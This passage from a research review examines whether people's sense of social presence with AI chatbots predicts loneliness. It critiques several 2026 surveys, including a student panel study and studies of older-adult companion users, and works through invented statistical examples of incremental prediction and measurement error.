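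The trial did not preregister a hypothesis that anthropomorphism on day 7 would predict loneliness on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano collected the data needed to test this, including loneliness on day 1, and made it public, so someone else could run the analysis. With 78 people, it would reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.3 or more. It would also provide little evidence about whether anthropomorphism adds to reliance, because few participants seem to have become reliant. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, only 22% of respondents said they had kept using the chatbot, compared with 62% for the word games.

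### Feeling supported by a chatbot

The study closest to the full design is Hu (2026), *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times over a semester, about eight weeks apart. Hu adapted a questionnaire about support from people online, changing "People online show concern for me" to "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for". The questionnaire isn't a presence scale, because other items cover information and practical help, which can be useful without feeling like company.

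Feeling supported in the first survey didn't significantly predict loneliness in the second (β = −0.04). But feeling supported in the second survey predicted less loneliness in the third (β = −0.17), after adjustment for earlier loneliness, social anxiety, depression and other factors. On a loneliness scale from 8 to 32, students one standard deviation higher on support scored about 0.9 points lower.

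Hu also found a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Students who felt more supported by chatbots tended to be more anxious about social interaction eight weeks later (β = 0.16 in both intervals), and more anxious students tended to become lonelier. Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect on loneliness of about 0.04. This could be an early sign of displacement, if students who practise talking to a chatbot get less comfortable with people, but it isn't direct evidence because Hu did not measure how much time students spent with others.

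The benefit was also concentrated among students who already had strong support from people. For them, the coefficient linking chatbot support to later loneliness was −0.29, compared with a non-significant −0.02 for students with weak support from people. Perhaps chatbots can help students work out what to say to their friends, which is only useful to students who have friends.

These results warrant caution, particularly those from the third survey. Support from people barely predicted loneliness in the second survey (β = −0.05) but predicted it strongly in the third (β = −0.45), a surprisingly large change in eight weeks. The depression figures are also hard to reconcile. Average scores and their spread were almost the same in the second and third surveys, yet Hu reports that 55% of students passed the screening threshold in one and 73% in the other. The model controls for depression, so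 an error in those figures could affect the main result.

Hu also recruited whole classes without recording which class each participant was in. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so the p-values may make the results look more certain than they are. The main model included neither time spent on chatbots nor reliance, so even if perceived support were a good substitute for presence, the study couldn't show whether it adds any predictive value beyond those two measures.

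### Closer to the chatbot but about as lonely

A one-time survey can show how strongly felt presence and loneliness are connected, but not who becomes lonelier. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) found a weak connection. The study surveyed 467 American and British adults who used AI for social purposes, and sorted them into five groups by their motives and their relationship with the chatbot. One of its five measures, connective coordination, covers feeling in tune and together with the AI, so it is closely related to social presence.

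| Group | Share of users | Connective coordination (1 to 7) | Loneliness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.57 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.87 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.28 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.46 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.69 | 2.63 |

The disengaged and intimate-casual groups were almost equally lonely, although their connective coordination scores differed by 2.6 points. The most bonded users were the least lonely, which fits the idea that felt presence relieves loneliness better than the idea that it reflects loneliness. But that group contained only about 30 people, and its loneliness didn't differ significantly from that of either the disengaged or the intimate-casual group. Some of its members may also form close bonds easily, with humans as well as chatbots.

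Group membership accounted for 4% of the variation in loneliness and 34% of the variation in how far the AI met people's need for closeness. The second figure is higher partly because the closeness questions were about what interacting with the AI did for the person, while the loneliness questions were about the previous two weeks in general.

In *Dual Chain-Mediation of GenAI Chatbots on Loneliness* (2026), Wang and Xu surveyed 516 Chinese chatbot users. They used social presence theory to argue that users come to trust a chatbot that seems social and may then be upset when it makes mistakes, but they measured trust and negative emotions, not presence. The indirect effect of chatbot use on loneliness through trust and then negative emotions was 0.009, and the whole model accounted for 3.5% of the variation in loneliness. Even if presence produced all of that trust, this indirect effect would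 be too small to help identify lonely users.

### What presence would have to add

Even if a future study finds that presence correlates with later loneliness, researchers would still need to know whether the presence score adds to what they can predict from the information they already have. They can test this, which is called incremental prediction, by fitting a model without presence, then adding presence and measuring how much more of the variation in loneliness the model explains.

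*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, by Lifeng Chen, Xiucai Yang and Hong Chang, examines whether emotional dependence on AI helps explain loneliness beyond frequency of use and other circumstances. They surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. Among those users, frequency of use, human contacts, health, recent bereavement and other circumstances together explained 23.5% of the variation in loneliness. Adding four questions about dependence to the model, such as whether the person felt unsettled when the AI was unavailable, raised this to 37.4%.

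That is a large improvement for four questions. Each extra point of dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9. Frequency of use had no clear independent association with loneliness. Everyone answered only once, so loneliness may have led people to depend more on a chatbot, rather than the reverse.

The same survey found that companionship users as a whole were less lonely than other people, by about 1.2 points at an average level of human contact. The gap was 1.6 points among people with fairly few contacts and 0.7 among those with many. In Hu's study, by contrast, students with strong human support seemed to benefit most. The two studies used different populations and measures, and the older adults in the survey chose whether to use a companion, so neither result establishes who benefits.

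The Guangzhou findings suggest that presence scores may not distinguish contented users from dependent ones. Both may feel strongly that the chatbot is company, but the contented user is likely to be less lonely. Presence could therefore be clearly linked to reliance but only weakly to loneliness.

Suppose, as an invented example, that presence correlates at 0.50 with reliance and 0.10 with loneliness, and that reliance correlates at 0.30 with loneliness. When a model uses both to predict loneliness, the standardised coefficient for presence is:

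β for presence = (0.10 − 0.50 × 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) = −0.07

The same calculation for reliance gives (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.10) ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. Presence correlates positively with loneliness, but its coefficient is negative after accounting for reliance. If presence were connected with loneliness only through reliance, their correlation would be 0.50 × 0.30, or 0.15. The actual correlation is 0.10, so among people who are equally reliant, those who feel more presence are slightly less lonely.

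Reliance alone explains 0.30², or 9.0%, of the variation in loneliness. Reliance and presence together explain (−0.067 × 0.10) + (0.333 × 0.30), or 9.3%. The presence score adds about 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to justify a longer questionnaire. If the correlation between presence and loneliness had been 0.30 instead of 0.10, presence would have added 3 percentage points.

Presence could still be harmful even if its coefficient is small after adjusting for reliance, because that coefficient leaves out any harm presence does by making people reliant on the chatbot. A company considering a more lifelike voice would want to know about that harm, although a researcher might be able to identify lonely users without the presence score.

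Presence can also appear to predict loneliness beyond what reliance predicts, even when it doesn't. Suppose presence is linked to loneliness only through reliance, with true correlations of 0.60 between presence and reliance and 0.40 between reliance and loneliness. If the reliance scale has a reliability of 0.70 and the other two scales measure without error, presence will have a coefficient of about 0.10 in a model that includes both predictors, when it should be zero. This happens because presence is correlated with the part of reliance that the scale missed. In a survey of 1,000 people, that coefficient would usually be statistically significant.

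Presence can add less to a prediction of loneliness when other questions already explain more of it. In their survey of companion users, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes accounted for about 50% of the variation in loneliness with factors such as neuroticism. In the invented example, where the model contains only reliance before presence is added, a single survey would need about 2,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.3 points that presence adds. In a study over time, starting loneliness would explain much of the variation in later loneliness, which would make estimates more precise but leave less for presence to predict.
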